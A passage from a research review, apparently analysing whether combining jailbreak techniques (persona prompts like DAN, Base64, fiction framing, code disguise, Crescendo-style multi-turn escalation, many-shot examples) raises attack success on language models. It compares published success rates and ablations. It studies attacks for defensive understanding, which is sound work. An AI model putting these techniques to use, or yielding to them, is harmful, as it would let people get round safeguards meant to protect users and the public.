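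The researchers also asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "no" to "yes", while pushing them along the refusal direction still produced a "no". The two directions therefore have different effects. Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal in place.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of successful jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B and found that each left a different pattern. The three were the persona attack DAN, the rewriting method PAIR, and CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task.

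| Attack | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN (persona) | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR (rewriting) | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| CodeAttack (disguise as code) | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Different techniques can thus weaken different signals, as the separate-checks account requires. But under that account, every check must fail before the model complies, and here suppressing one signal was enough. The two signals may instead work in sequence, where the model has to register the harm and then turn that into a refusal. Disrupting either step would let the attack through.

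Combining techniques helps less if the defenses work like a chain, where breaking any one link is enough. Suppose a persona breaks one link on 30% of requests, and rewriting independently breaks the other on 30%. Together they break at least one link on 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% of requests. The increase from 30% to 51% is much smaller than the increase from 4% to 64% in the example with two separate checks.

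The last column of the table suggests another obstacle, since with DAN and PAIR the signals for harm and refusal returned once the model was writing the harmful answer. Chua and colleagues believe this was too late to change the model's course. A component that disguises the answer might keep those signals weak, which would fit the earlier Base64 result, but the researchers did not test this.

Developers can also build separate checks into a model. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3 8B trained to have several refusal directions. Jailbreak prompts weakened five of them by 10% to 58% but did not suppress all the directions at once. One attack can therefore affect several refusal directions unequally. Because the training created those directions, this result is weak evidence about ordinary models.

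### Whether harmless load weakens refusal

The crudest form of the overload account implies that any extra text should help. Arditi and colleagues tested something close to this on a model with 1.8 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with a machine-optimised suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The optimised suffix suppressed the refusal signal almost to the level of harmless requests, while the random suffixes left it high. The optimised suffix also shifted the attention of important model components from the request to itself. So a distraction can weaken refusal, but added length alone did not. The experiment covered only one model and one optimised suffix, and a random string gives the model no task to perform.

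Harmless reasoning is a better test of load. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that Qwen3-14B's refusal signal for harmful requests weakened as the model's preceding harmless reasoning grew longer, and they found a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b. This supports the overload account, but it fits the threshold account equally well, because the reasoning may just lower the score. The two accounts are compatible, since overload could be one way the signal weakens enough to fall below the threshold.

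None of the three accounts has been established for combinations in general. Ball et al. and Chua et al. included jailbreaks that are combinations, such as DAN, but did not compare a combination with its components. A direct test would record the harm and refusal signals for the same requests under component A, component B, both together, and A with a harmless task as demanding as B. If there are separate checks, A and B should weaken different signals, and the model should comply only when both are weak. If there is a threshold, A and B should weaken the same signal, and the combination should weaken it more than either does alone. If overload is the cause, adding the harmless task to A should work about as well as adding B.

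## What controlled comparisons of combined and single techniques found

Researchers can measure whether a combination works better than its components without knowing why it works. They send the same requests to the same model with each component alone and with the components together, then compare the success rates. The student contest that Giarrusso and colleagues recorded had no such control.

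Controlled comparisons have found both synergy and interference between jailbreak techniques. A combination has synergy if it succeeds more often than its best component alone. Interference occurs when one component weakens or erases another, so that the combination does worse than its best component.

### Three to five components in one prompt

In April and May 2023, Wei and colleagues tested about 30 attacks on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4 and half from Anthropic's red-teaming data, so the models had been through safety training informed by examples like these. The researchers ran each model at its least random setting, collected one answer for each combination of attack and request, and labelled the answers by hand because many were encoded or garbled.

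Three of the attacks combined techniques. The first put prefix injection (an instruction to begin the answer with an agreeable phrase), refusal suppression and Base64 into a single prompt. The second added rules about style to these, and the third added a request for content typical of a particular kind of website.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% | 3% |
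| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| These three combined | 56% | 66% | 0% |
| With style rules added | 69% | 84% | 3% |
| With website content added too | 94% | 81% | 3% |

The three-part attack showed synergy on both models. On GPT-4, it succeeded on 18 requests, compared with 11 for Base64, its best component. On Claude, it succeeded on 21, compared with 12.

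It is harder to tell which components were responsible. Adding the website component raised the number of successes on GPT-4 from 22 to 30, but on Claude the number went from 27 to 26. A similar technique used alone, asking for a Wikipedia article on the forbidden topic, had succeeded 38% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude. This suggests that a component has to work alone before it can add anything to a combination, but prefix injection may be an exception. It never worked alone on Claude, yet it was part of all three combinations. Wei and colleagues did not test those combinations without it, so it is unclear whether it contributed nothing or became useful once the request was encoded.

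The researchers repeated the test of their strongest attacks on 317 further requests, which GPT-4 had written and which both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked plainly. They did not look at these requests until they had collected the data. The largest combination succeeded on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude, so its high success rate was not limited to the original 32 requests. They did not test the separate components on the larger set, so the evidence for synergy comes only from the original 32.

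Combining techniques had the opposite effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Prefix injection and refusal suppression each succeeded on 28% of requests, but combining them with Base64 reduced this to zero. Nearly all the model's answers to the combinations were off topic or unintelligible, and it also failed a harmless question about a mythical creature presented in the same way. The combinations failed because the model could not read Base64 reliably, not because it had become more cautious. AIM, a popular role-play prompt in plain English, succeeded on the same model 97% of the time.

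The same experiment also tested AIM and Evil Confidant, two popular prompts with much the same components: a persona, instructions to behave unethically and a fixed marker at the start of each answer. On GPT-4, AIM succeeded on 75% of requests and Evil Confidant on none. The difference comes from their wording, which a list of components does not capture.

The experiment also includes a rare test of adding a single instruction, and the effect varied widely by model. When Wei and colleagues added an instruction to begin with a title to their request for a Wikipedia article, the success rate rose from 38% to 50% on GPT-4 and from 3% to 53% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but stayed at zero on Claude.

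### The same parts in separate messages

Beating the best component is a fairly easy test, because an attacker who knows three techniques can simply try each in turn. Wei and colleagues do not make this comparison, but their figures allow an estimate. If the techniques succeed independently with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that at least one of them works on a given request is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃).

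For GPT-4, the three components succeeded on 7, 8 and 11 of the 32 requests, which gives

1 − (25/32)(24/32)(21/32) ≈ 62%.

The combined prompt reached 56%, slightly less than three separate messages would have achieved. For Claude, the counts were 0, 5 and 12. The same calculation gives 47% for three separate messages, well below the combined prompt's 66%.

A similar but approximate estimate is possible for the larger combinations. The figures below use a rule against long words in place of the style component and the Wikipedia request in place of the website component, because these are the closest equivalents that the researchers tested alone.

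| Components | GPT-4, combined | GPT-4, separate (estimate) | Claude, combined | Claude, separate (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 56% | 62% | 66% | 47% |
| Four | 69% | 70% | 84% | 60% |
| Five | 94% | 81% | 81% | 60% |

On GPT-4, only the five-part attack does better than its parts would do separately. On Claude, all three do.

The assumption of independence probably overstates how well the separate messages would do. A mild request is likely to succeed with several techniques and an alarming one with none, so the successes overlap, and trying every technique covers fewer requests than the formula predicts. So the true figure for GPT-4 may well be below 62%. The gap between 56% and 62% also means little with so few requests, because the 95% confidence interval for 18 successes out of 32 is about 39% to 72%.

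For Claude, a stronger argument does not require assuming independence. The three components had 17 successes in total, so they covered at most 17 of the 32 requests, while the combination succeeded on 21. There must therefore be at least four requests on which each component failed alone but all three succeeded together. The same conclusion does not follow for GPT-4, where the components had 26 successes in total and could have covered anywhere from 11 to 26 requests.

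Combining techniques in one prompt helps an attacker more when attempts are limited, for example when a provider bans users after one or two suspicious messages. The advantage shrinks if the attacker can keep trying. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the three combinations that Wei and colleagues tested hardly ever succeeded, but for every request, at least one of the 28 attacks they counted did.

### Every pair of twelve techniques

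Wei and colleagues chose which techniques to combine, whereas Bugnot and colleagues tested every ordered pair of their twelve rewriting steps. Their target models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek's chat model, none of which was new when the study appeared in May 2026. The researchers wanted models that refuse plain requests but do not block every weak technique, because a model that blocks everything would show no differences between techniques.

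They first ran each step alone.

| Technique | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional scenario | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| False claims about what is acceptable | 16.3% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| Fallacious arguments | 14.4% | 12.2% | 13.9% |
| Claims of special privileges | 12.9% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Persona | 8.3% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Invented examples of compliance | 7.7% | 19.2% | 2.8% |
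| A sentence for the model to complete | 6.7% | 15.5% | 1.7% |
| Translation | 6.2% | 24.4% | 4.4% |
| Encryption | 4.0% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Paraphrase | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Scattered symbols | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| An order to ignore earlier instructions | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Fiction is far ahead of everything else. On GPT-4 Turbo, the other eleven techniques average 3.4%.

A pair then had to meet two criteria. Both techniques had to persist in the final prompt, and the pair had to beat its better component:

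rate(A then B, where both persist) > max(rate(A), rate(B)).

A language model judged the answers and accepted only those that were unsafe and fulfilled the original request. The researchers checked the judge's safety verdicts against human labels for 10,798 other outputs, and about 94% were right.

Only 5% to 14% of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) met both criteria, depending on the target model. No pair met them on all three models. For example, some pairs that ended with invented examples of compliance worked on DeepSeek's model and GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4 Turbo.

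Fiction accounts for part of this. It appears in 22 of the 132 pairs, and each of those had to beat a technique that alone succeeded on 47% to 70% of requests. When fiction came second, several pairs did much better than their first step alone, but still worse than fiction alone. When fiction came first, the results were generally even lower. Bugnot and colleagues' measurements do not support an example they give in their discussion of techniques that reinforce each other, which is fiction followed by a false claim. The measurements suggest that the second step mostly made the fiction less effective.

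Attacks could fail even when both techniques remained in the prompt. When the researchers paired the order to ignore earlier instructions with scattered symbols, translation, encryption or paraphrase, both techniques survived in an average of 338 of the 520 prompts, but these pairs succeeded only 0.76% of the time. The loss of a technique therefore cannot explain the low success rate.

The method makes the headline figure understate how well combinations work. The total of 132 pairs includes those that Bugnot and colleagues excluded because their techniques persisted together less often than those of the median pair. About 10% to 28% of the remaining half were successful. The attack was also deliberately unsophisticated. A person would have noticed and repaired a prompt that a rewriting step had spoiled. The researchers describe their results as a lower bound on the threat.

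Other features could distort the comparison in either direction. The success rates for single techniques cover all 520 requests, while those for pairs cover only some of them. If the rewriting model handled mild requests better than alarming ones, the pairs were tested on a milder, easier set of requests than the single techniques were.

The second criterion also makes no allowance for chance, so a pair passes even if it beats its better component by a fraction of a percentage point. This leniency strengthens the negative finding. If a typical pair were exactly as effective as its better component, chance would put about half of the pairs ahead. Far fewer than half were ahead, even among those that passed the persistence filter, so most pairs were probably worse than their better component.

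### Tests of purpose-built combinations

In several smaller studies, researchers take an attack designed as a whole and remove parts of it, which is called an ablation. This is a natural way to find out which parts matter, but the results are limited by which versions the researchers test.

Shida and colleagues report that their attack on gpt-oss-20b, which combines a comparison, a persona and a self-rating, succeeded in five of seven categories (71.4%), against one of seven (14.3%) for a single technique. The team prepared ten prompts in each category, such as phishing or illegal drugs, but the ablation counts successful categories, so each percentage is based on only seven results. They do not explain how many of the ten prompts had to succeed for a category to count.

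| Version | Successful categories |
|---|---|
| Comparison only | 1 of 7 |
| Comparison and persona | 2 of 7 |
| Persona and self-rating | 3 of 7 |
| Comparison and self-rating | 5 of 7 |
| All three | 5 of 7 |

If two attacks were equally effective, a difference as large as one category against five would still arise by chance about 10% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. A larger problem is that the researchers never ran the persona or the self-rating alone. The self-rating appears in all three of the best versions and might have succeeded in five categories by itself, in which case there would be no synergy. Shida and colleagues also plot success against the number of components and describe an upward trend, but adding a third component to the best pair did not improve its results.

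Liang, Huang and Chen (2026) provide a more complete ablation in *EquaCode*. Their attack recasts the request as an equation whose unknown is the forbidden content, then embeds the equation in unfinished program code. They tested the equation alone, the code alone and the two together on six models, with 50 requests per model. The formula for independent attempts can add another column to their results.

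| Target model | Equation alone | Code alone | Both, separately (estimate) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42% | 66% | 80% | 94% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 54% | 68% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16% | 26% | 38% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 54% | 69% | 70% |

The result for GPT-4o mini is the clearest case of synergy in these studies. Used alone, the two parts succeeded on 8 and 13 of the 50 requests, so together they covered at most 21. The combination succeeded on 37, so it worked on at least 16 requests where both parts had failed. By the same reasoning, there were at least two such requests for GPT-4o.

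On GPT-4 Turbo, the code alone did as well as the combination, so Liang and colleagues' statement that the combination outperforms either part on every model is not quite right. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the difference was two requests, though both models left hardly any room for improvement. On Llama 3.1 70B, the combination beat its better part by 16 points but did no better than two separate attempts probably would have.

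Both parts of the attack divide the request into a person, some tools and a series of steps, and this division alone might have explained the attack's success. A control experiment used the same division in plain language, without an equation or code. It succeeded only 17% of the time on average, but 76% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The models ran at their default settings, which include some randomness, so a second attempt with a single part might have succeeded on some of the 16 requests. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged all the answers in the ablation, including its own. If it was more likely to accept an answer laid out as working code, the versions with code would look more effective than they were. But that would not easily explain the gap between the code alone and the combination, because both produce code.

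### When an attack already hides the request

The third design tests the effect of adding techniques to an attack that already works. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Distract Large Language Models for Automatic Jailbreak Attack*, had one language model write jailbreak templates for another. Each template hides the harmful request as a side task within a long, unrelated task, then tells the target model to drop the main task and concentrate on the side task. A program kept the templates that worked best on 50 requests.

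The researchers then lightly rewrote the requests before inserting them into the finished templates, by misspelling sensitive words, changing the sentence structure, inserting meaningless characters or translating part of the text. All four changes lowered the best template's success rate, from 70% to between 59% and 67% on Llama 2 and from 67% to between 57% and 61% on GPT-3.5. Encoding the requests in Morse code lowered it to 0% on Llama 2 and 5% on GPT-3.5.

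Xiao and colleagues suspect that the template already hid the request well enough, and that further disguise only made the request harder for the model to understand. This fits the idea that a second component adds little if it does the same job as the first. EquaCode doesn't fit that idea well, because an equation and a piece of code are both disguises, yet they worked much better together than alone. Perhaps the equation also gives the model something definite to complete, but the published tests can't confirm or rule that out.

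The table shows how translation affected attack success rates on GPT-4, for the best template and for any of the best five.

| Language of the request | Best template | Any of the best five |
|---|---|---|
| English | 38% | 44% |
| Bengali | 32% | 60% |
| Zulu | 34% | 76% |

With English requests, the four extra templates added only 6 points, so the five must have succeeded on largely the same requests. With Zulu requests, they added 42 points. Translation seems to have made the templates succeed on different requests, which helps an attacker who has five attempts. It slightly lowered the best template's single-attempt success rate but greatly raised the five-attempt rate, so whether it appears to help depends on which rate is reported.

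Even so, this result is not evidence of synergy, because Xiao and colleagues did not try the translated requests without a template. Translation alone might have done as well. Their judge was a model they had fine-tuned themselves, and the judges in Nguyen and colleagues' benchmarking study disagreed more about translation than about any other technique. The test was also somewhat unfair to the combinations, since the program had selected the templates for their success with ordinary English requests. It might have found better templates if it had searched with Zulu requests from the start.

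A separate ablation of the templates suggests a different reason to combine techniques. The researchers removed either the unrelated task or the instruction to drop it.

| Version of the template | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 34% | 34% |
| Without the unrelated task | 2% | 34% |
| Without the instruction to drop it | 36% | 8% |

With a single attempt, the unrelated task accounted for all of the combined attack's success on Llama 2, and the instruction accounted for all of it on GPT-3.5. The combination did no better than the more effective component on either model, so there was no synergy by the usual definition. With five attempts, the combination led by 10 points on Llama 2 and 4 on GPT-3.5. Using both components would still be sensible against an unfamiliar model, because the combination worked on both models without the attacker needing to know which component was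 effective.

Each version's figure comes from a single search. In another of the team's experiments, results from repeated searches with the same settings varied by about 14 percentage points either way. That variation is too small to explain the drops from 34% to 2% and 8%, but the difference between 34% and 36% is only one request. The last version also kept a simpler instruction to begin with an agreeable phrase, so it did not test the unrelated task alone.

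### Why the results differ

Wei and colleagues found large gains from combining techniques, while Bugnot and colleagues' mutator-chain study found that combining usually makes an attack less effective. Much of the apparent contradiction arises because Wei and colleagues estimated how well a good combination can do, and Bugnot and colleagues estimated how often an arbitrary pair is a good one. If about one pair in ten helps, a person with some understanding of the techniques may find one quickly, even though a program that chains them at random will mostly fail.

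The data from Wei and colleagues show the same contrast. They describe ten of their attacks as combinations, including the popular role-play prompts. On Claude, the best of the ten succeeded on 84% of requests, the average was 25%, and five never succeeded. Some of those failures reflect Claude's resistance to role-play in general, but even on GPT-4 the average was 51%, compared with 94% for the best. The results for the three numbered combinations alone therefore make combining techniques look more effective than it was across all ten.

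How the techniques were joined also matters, though less than one might expect. In the mutator chains, the second step could damage the first without removing it entirely. For example, a paraphrase can keep a story but drop the details that made it persuasive. Wei and colleagues combined their techniques in a single prompt themselves, so they could make sure that each kept its full strength.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the other studies don't fit it. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, the added rewriting changed only the request and left the template intact, yet it still did not help. EquaCode puts one technique inside the other, and the attack worked very well. Its designers wrote the two parts to fit together, so that the terms of the equation reappear in the code. How well the parts fit appears to matter more than whether they are nested or side by side, but this is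 a judgement from a handful of cases, and no study has varied the fit while keeping the techniques the same.

How much a combination appears to help depends on the baseline. The three-part attack on GPT-4 reached 56%, which is twice the average of its components, 22 points above the best of them, and about 5 points below the estimate for trying all three separately. A paper could truthfully present this as a doubling, a solid improvement or a slight loss. Similarly, adding fiction to a weak technique works much better than the weak technique alone but worse than fiction alone.

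A stricter baseline still is the best single attack available, even if it isn't one of the components. Beating its own parts doesn't make a combination useful to an attacker if something simpler beats it. On Llama 3.1 405B, EquaCode succeeded on 17.9% of 520 requests and a rival method, FlipAttack, on 27.5%, although FlipAttack has 16 variants and finding the best one takes extra queries. Averaged over six models, EquaCode did better, with 79.0% against 74.9%. Liang and colleagues took the FlipAttack figures from an earlier paper, so small differences are weak evidence that either method is better.

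The target model also has to understand the combined prompt. This explains why the Base64 combinations collapsed on GPT-3.5 Turbo and probably why Morse code failed in the distraction study. Combinations do not need the most capable model, however, since EquaCode's largest gain was on GPT-4o mini, where each part alone was weak. Combining techniques has the most room to help when the model can parse the prompt but no single technique already succeeds on nearly every request. If a model answers 98% of requests after one technique, a second can add little.

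The comparisons show that synergy exists. The combinations tested on Claude v1.3 and GPT-4o mini succeeded on more requests than their component techniques could have covered between them, which is hard to explain in any other way. The comparisons do not support the stronger claim that adding techniques generally makes an attack more effective. Adding a technique did not help in most of the pairs that Bugnot and colleagues tested, and neither did the light rewriting in the distraction study or the third component of the attack on gpt-oss-20b.

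It is unclear how far these results apply to current systems. Apart from gpt-oss-20b, the models in these ablations date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers tested them without the layered filters that now protect the most capable models. Liang and colleagues also ran EquaCode on five newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, and report an average success rate of 97.6%. But they ran only the complete attack on those models, so the code alone might have worked just as well. The comparisons also cover only techniques combined in a single message. Xiao and colleagues suspect that distraction would be a more serious weakness over several turns of conversation, but they did not test this.

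## Combining techniques across the turns of a conversation

The controlled comparisons tested each combination in a single message. In a longer conversation, an attacker can introduce the techniques one at a time and read the model's reply before choosing the next.

### What a conversation adds

A chat model usually receives the whole conversation again at every turn. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write the answer at turn *t* as

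rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁),

where M is the target model, qₜ is the new message and Hₜ₋₁ is everything that both sides have written so far. A conversation is therefore one prompt that keeps growing, and the target model writes much of it.

An attacker can spread a combination of techniques across several turns. Early messages can establish a fictional setting, a scholarly purpose or a private vocabulary before anything harmful comes up. The attacker can then split the request into questions that look harmless on their own, or approach it in small steps. Later messages can refer back to something the model has written, so the attacker may never have to state the request in full.

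Delivering the techniques in separate turns may also prevent some of them from interfering with each other. In the rewriting chains that Bugnot and colleagues tested, the second step often destroyed the first before the prompt reached the target model. In a conversation, an attacker can check that the model has understood a code word before relying on it.

### Crescendo

The best-known attack of this type is Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) describe in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. It opens with a general question about the topic and escalates by asking the model to expand or restyle parts of its answers. No message needs to contain harmful text. The researchers first ran it by hand on seven chat systems with ten tasks each, allowing up to four attempts per task. The models produced the forbidden content in 69 of the 70 cases, although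 an output filter on Google's Gemini service blocked the answer in two of them.

They also tested what the earlier turns contribute, using a three-message conversation with Llama 2 70B about swearing. The first message asked about the history of profanity, the second asked about one particular word, and the third asked the model to use that word, calling it only "it". The researchers estimated compliance from the probability that the answer would begin with "Sure" instead of "I", which usually opened a refusal. With both earlier messages, the probability was 99.9%. Without the first message, it fell to 17.3%. When the last message named the word and the rest of the conversation stayed the same, it was below 1%. This is only one mild example, and the first word of an answer is a rough measure, but the large differences suggest that the model's own earlier text made it more likely to comply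 in a way that an explicit request could not.

Russinovich and colleagues then automated the attack, with GPT-4 writing the messages. They ran it ten times on each of 50 harmful tasks, with up to ten rounds per run. If the target model refused, the program deleted the question from the conversation and tried another wording. The table gives the average success rate of a run and, in the other columns, the share of tasks on which at least one of the ten runs succeeded.

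| Attack | GPT-4, average run | GPT-4, any run | Gemini Pro, average run | Gemini Pro, any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many invented exchanges | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack (questions written in advance) | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

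The paper's abstract reports 29–61% higher performance on GPT-4, but those percentages are the gap divided by Crescendo's own success rate. The lead was 16 to 34 percentage points. GPT-4 also judged the answers, and a second GPT-4 check could reverse its verdicts. The researchers added that check mainly because the judge sometimes acknowledged that an answer fulfilled the task but did not mark it as a success.

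### Human attackers with half an hour

A few months later, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested whether defences that stopped automated single-message attacks would also stop human attackers. Up to three experienced red teamers from Scale AI, the company behind the study, worked separately on each of 240 harmful requests, with at most 30 minutes each and no limit on messages. Human reviewers and then GPT-4o had to confirm each success.

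All four defences protected versions of Llama 3 8B. RR and CYGNET disrupt the model's activations when harmful content starts to form. LAT trains the model to withstand deliberate disturbances of its activations, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through a harmful answer.

| Defence | Human attackers | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
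| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (in its developers' own tests) |

About 92% of the successful attacks took more than one turn, and they lasted 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. Attackers labelled each jailbreak only with its main tactic, so the data don't show how many techniques a typical conversation combined, but some attackers described combinations in their comments. RR tended to produce gibberish when certain terms came up, so several attackers first agreed with the model on harmless substitutes for those terms. One person attacking CYGNET found that an unusual style of input worked well with other tactics that the model would otherwise resist.

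The comments also explain why Crescendo's program deletes refusals. With RR and LAT, attackers found it hard to recover a conversation once the model had refused or broken down, and they often had to start again or return to an earlier point. The conversation history can apparently make either further refusals or further compliance more likely.

Li and colleagues warn against using the table to compare human and automated attacks directly. The human attackers had several turns, could choose randomness settings and were very skilled, while some of the automated attacks had access to the model's internals. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of a multi-turn conversation from the effect of using a human attacker. The researchers suggest limiting people to one message in future work to help separate the two.

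### Adding techniques to a long list of examples

An attacker can also make up the earlier turns of a conversation. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled a prompt with up to hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and then added the real request. The whole dialogue goes to the model as one query, so the attacker gets no feedback between turns. The basic form of the attack needs API access, because ordinary chat services don't let users insert invented turns.

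On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently. The relationship was regular enough to write as a formula:

−E[log P(harmful answer)] = C n^(−α) + K,

where *n* is the number of examples. C sets the starting level, α sets how fast the model picks up the pattern, and K is the limit as *n* grows. Lower values mean a more effective attack. In an invented case with C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the typical probability of the harmful answer is about 2% with one example, 37% with 16 and 61% with 64. A second technique that halved C would let 16 examples do the work of 64.

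Anil and colleagues tested two such additions. One was an instruction to begin with an agreeable phrase, which exploits competing objectives. Adding it to every example raised the probability of a harmful answer at all the prompt lengths tested, so an attacker needed fewer examples. The other was a machine-optimised suffix, which helped greatly when there were no examples but much less in longer prompts. The researchers suspect that the suffix depends on its position in the text, which changes with each added example. They did not try optimising the suffix for a prompt that already contained the examples, so the poor result may reflect how they combined the techniques.

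The choice of examples also mattered. Examples from one unrelated category of harm failed to elicit deceptive content, but a varied mixture from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. The hybrid attack in *PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025) chooses examples to suit the topic of the request and adds affirming phrases and demonstrations of mistakes. The paper reports that this hybrid clearly outperforms the basic attack in long prompts. Defences can also be combined. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found that fine-tuning and cleaning the input each helped somewhat, and that using both significantly reduced the attack's effectiveness.

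### Reasoning models as attackers

The human study was expensive because it needed skilled people. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) replaced them with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The team's 2025 preprint describes the experiment. The team gave four of these models instructions to jailbreak a target, including a list of persuasive strategies, and then let them hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models unsupervised. The experiment used 70 harmful requests. Three language models rated every answer from 0 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also among the targets.

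The overall success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests succeeded in at least one pairing of attacker and target. Each request had 36 pairings, so this figure is a poor guide to how often a single conversation succeeded. As an attacker, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one of the nine targets on 90% of requests, and Qwen3 235B did so on 12.9%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, or confused its role and began defending against the jailbreak. At least one attacker jailbroke DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of requests and Claude 4 Sonnet on 2.9%, or two requests.

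Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the four attackers, labelled 85% of the messages as using flattery or rapport-building, 69% as giving an educational or research purpose, 66% as using a hypothetical frame and 44% as using dense technical jargon. These shares add up to 264%, so many messages must have used several tactics at once. Most of the tactics came from the list in the attackers' instructions, and Hagendorff and colleagues saw little creativity beyond it, but the models chose which tactics to use and when.

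When asked directly, no target gave a maximum-score answer to more than 4.3% of the requests. The conversations clearly did better, but the attack allowed four conversations of ten turns per target, while the control allowed only one message.

### Whether the gain comes from more attempts

A general objection to multi-turn results is that they often come from an unequal comparison. A ten-turn conversation gives the target model ten chances to make a mistake, but researchers often compare it with one attempt at a single prompt. A fair test would give the single prompt as many attempts as the conversation has turns.

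Accounting for the number of attempts can make a large difference. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86% success with five turns and 35% with one, and attributes the improvement to adaptation over the conversation. But five independent single-turn attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, so repetition would probably achieve less, but the two published rates are not enough to show that the conversation itself helped.

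A Crescendo run takes up to ten queries, so it can be compared with ten single-query prompts full of invented exchanges. On GPT-4, ten of those prompts succeeded on 86% of the tasks, while an average Crescendo run succeeded on 56.2%. On Gemini Pro, the figures were 88% and 82.6%. The single prompts did at least as well for the same number of messages, but each contained about a hundred examples and was far longer than anything in a Crescendo conversation.

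Like Crescendo, PAIR revises its prompt after each refusal, but it sends each version to the target model in a new conversation. Its average success rate was lower than Crescendo's by 16 points on GPT-4 and 50 on Gemini Pro. The gap suggests that Crescendo benefits from the visible conversation history as well as from feedback and repetition. However, the two methods also give the attacking model different instructions, which may explain part of the gap.

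The experiment with omitted turns measured the probability of compliance with the same final message after different histories, so extra attempts cannot explain the difference between 17.3% and 99.9%. This shows that context can itself affect compliance, at least in that conversation.

In newer comparisons, researchers have tried to make the budgets more equal. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) limits conversations to five turns and gives PAIR five queries, which is close to the right control. *MultiBreak* (2026) compares single prompts with conversations about the same harmful goals, allowing one attempt at each. It finds that conversations succeed more often and that additional turns help. But one attempt at a conversation still uses several queries, and the single prompts came from a different method.

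Zhang and colleagues examined the budget most closely, but only among multi-turn attacks. They ran five attacks on 159 harmful requests, first with settings based on the original papers and up to 50 interactions, then with at most ten interactions and no restarts. They also checked how many successes survived if three judges had to agree. These are the results for GPT-5:

| Attack | Up to 50 interactions, own judge | Up to 10, own judge | Up to 10, all three judges |
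|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Crescendo has the lowest rate in the first column and the second highest in the last. Attacks that restart with a new strategy or repeatedly return to an earlier turn succeeded much less often when the budget shrank. Crescendo's success rate did not fall, so interactions beyond ten do not explain its results. This experiment does not show whether ten separate prompts would have matched it.

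X-Teaming plans a set of distinct strategies and tries them in turn, whereas Crescendo keeps one general strategy and varies only through randomness in its messages. In a test that held the rest of the procedure constant, Crescendo's messages reached a high success rate within a few runs, and X-Teaming's caught up gradually. Repeating one good approach was about as effective as trying a planned variety of approaches. A hybrid that combined Crescendo's messages with X-Teaming's rules for rewording and retrying beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 target models.

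The objection therefore accounts for a good part of the published gaps, and probably for most of the gap where a single prompt already works fairly often. It is weaker for well-defended models. If a single prompt succeeds 1% of the time, five independent attempts succeed only about 5% of the time, so a conversation can do better even if its format helps only a little. It may also be wrong to measure the attacker's budget in messages. An attacker who risks a ban after a few suspicious messages may prefer ten innocuous questions to ten prompts full of harmful examples.

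### What a filter can see

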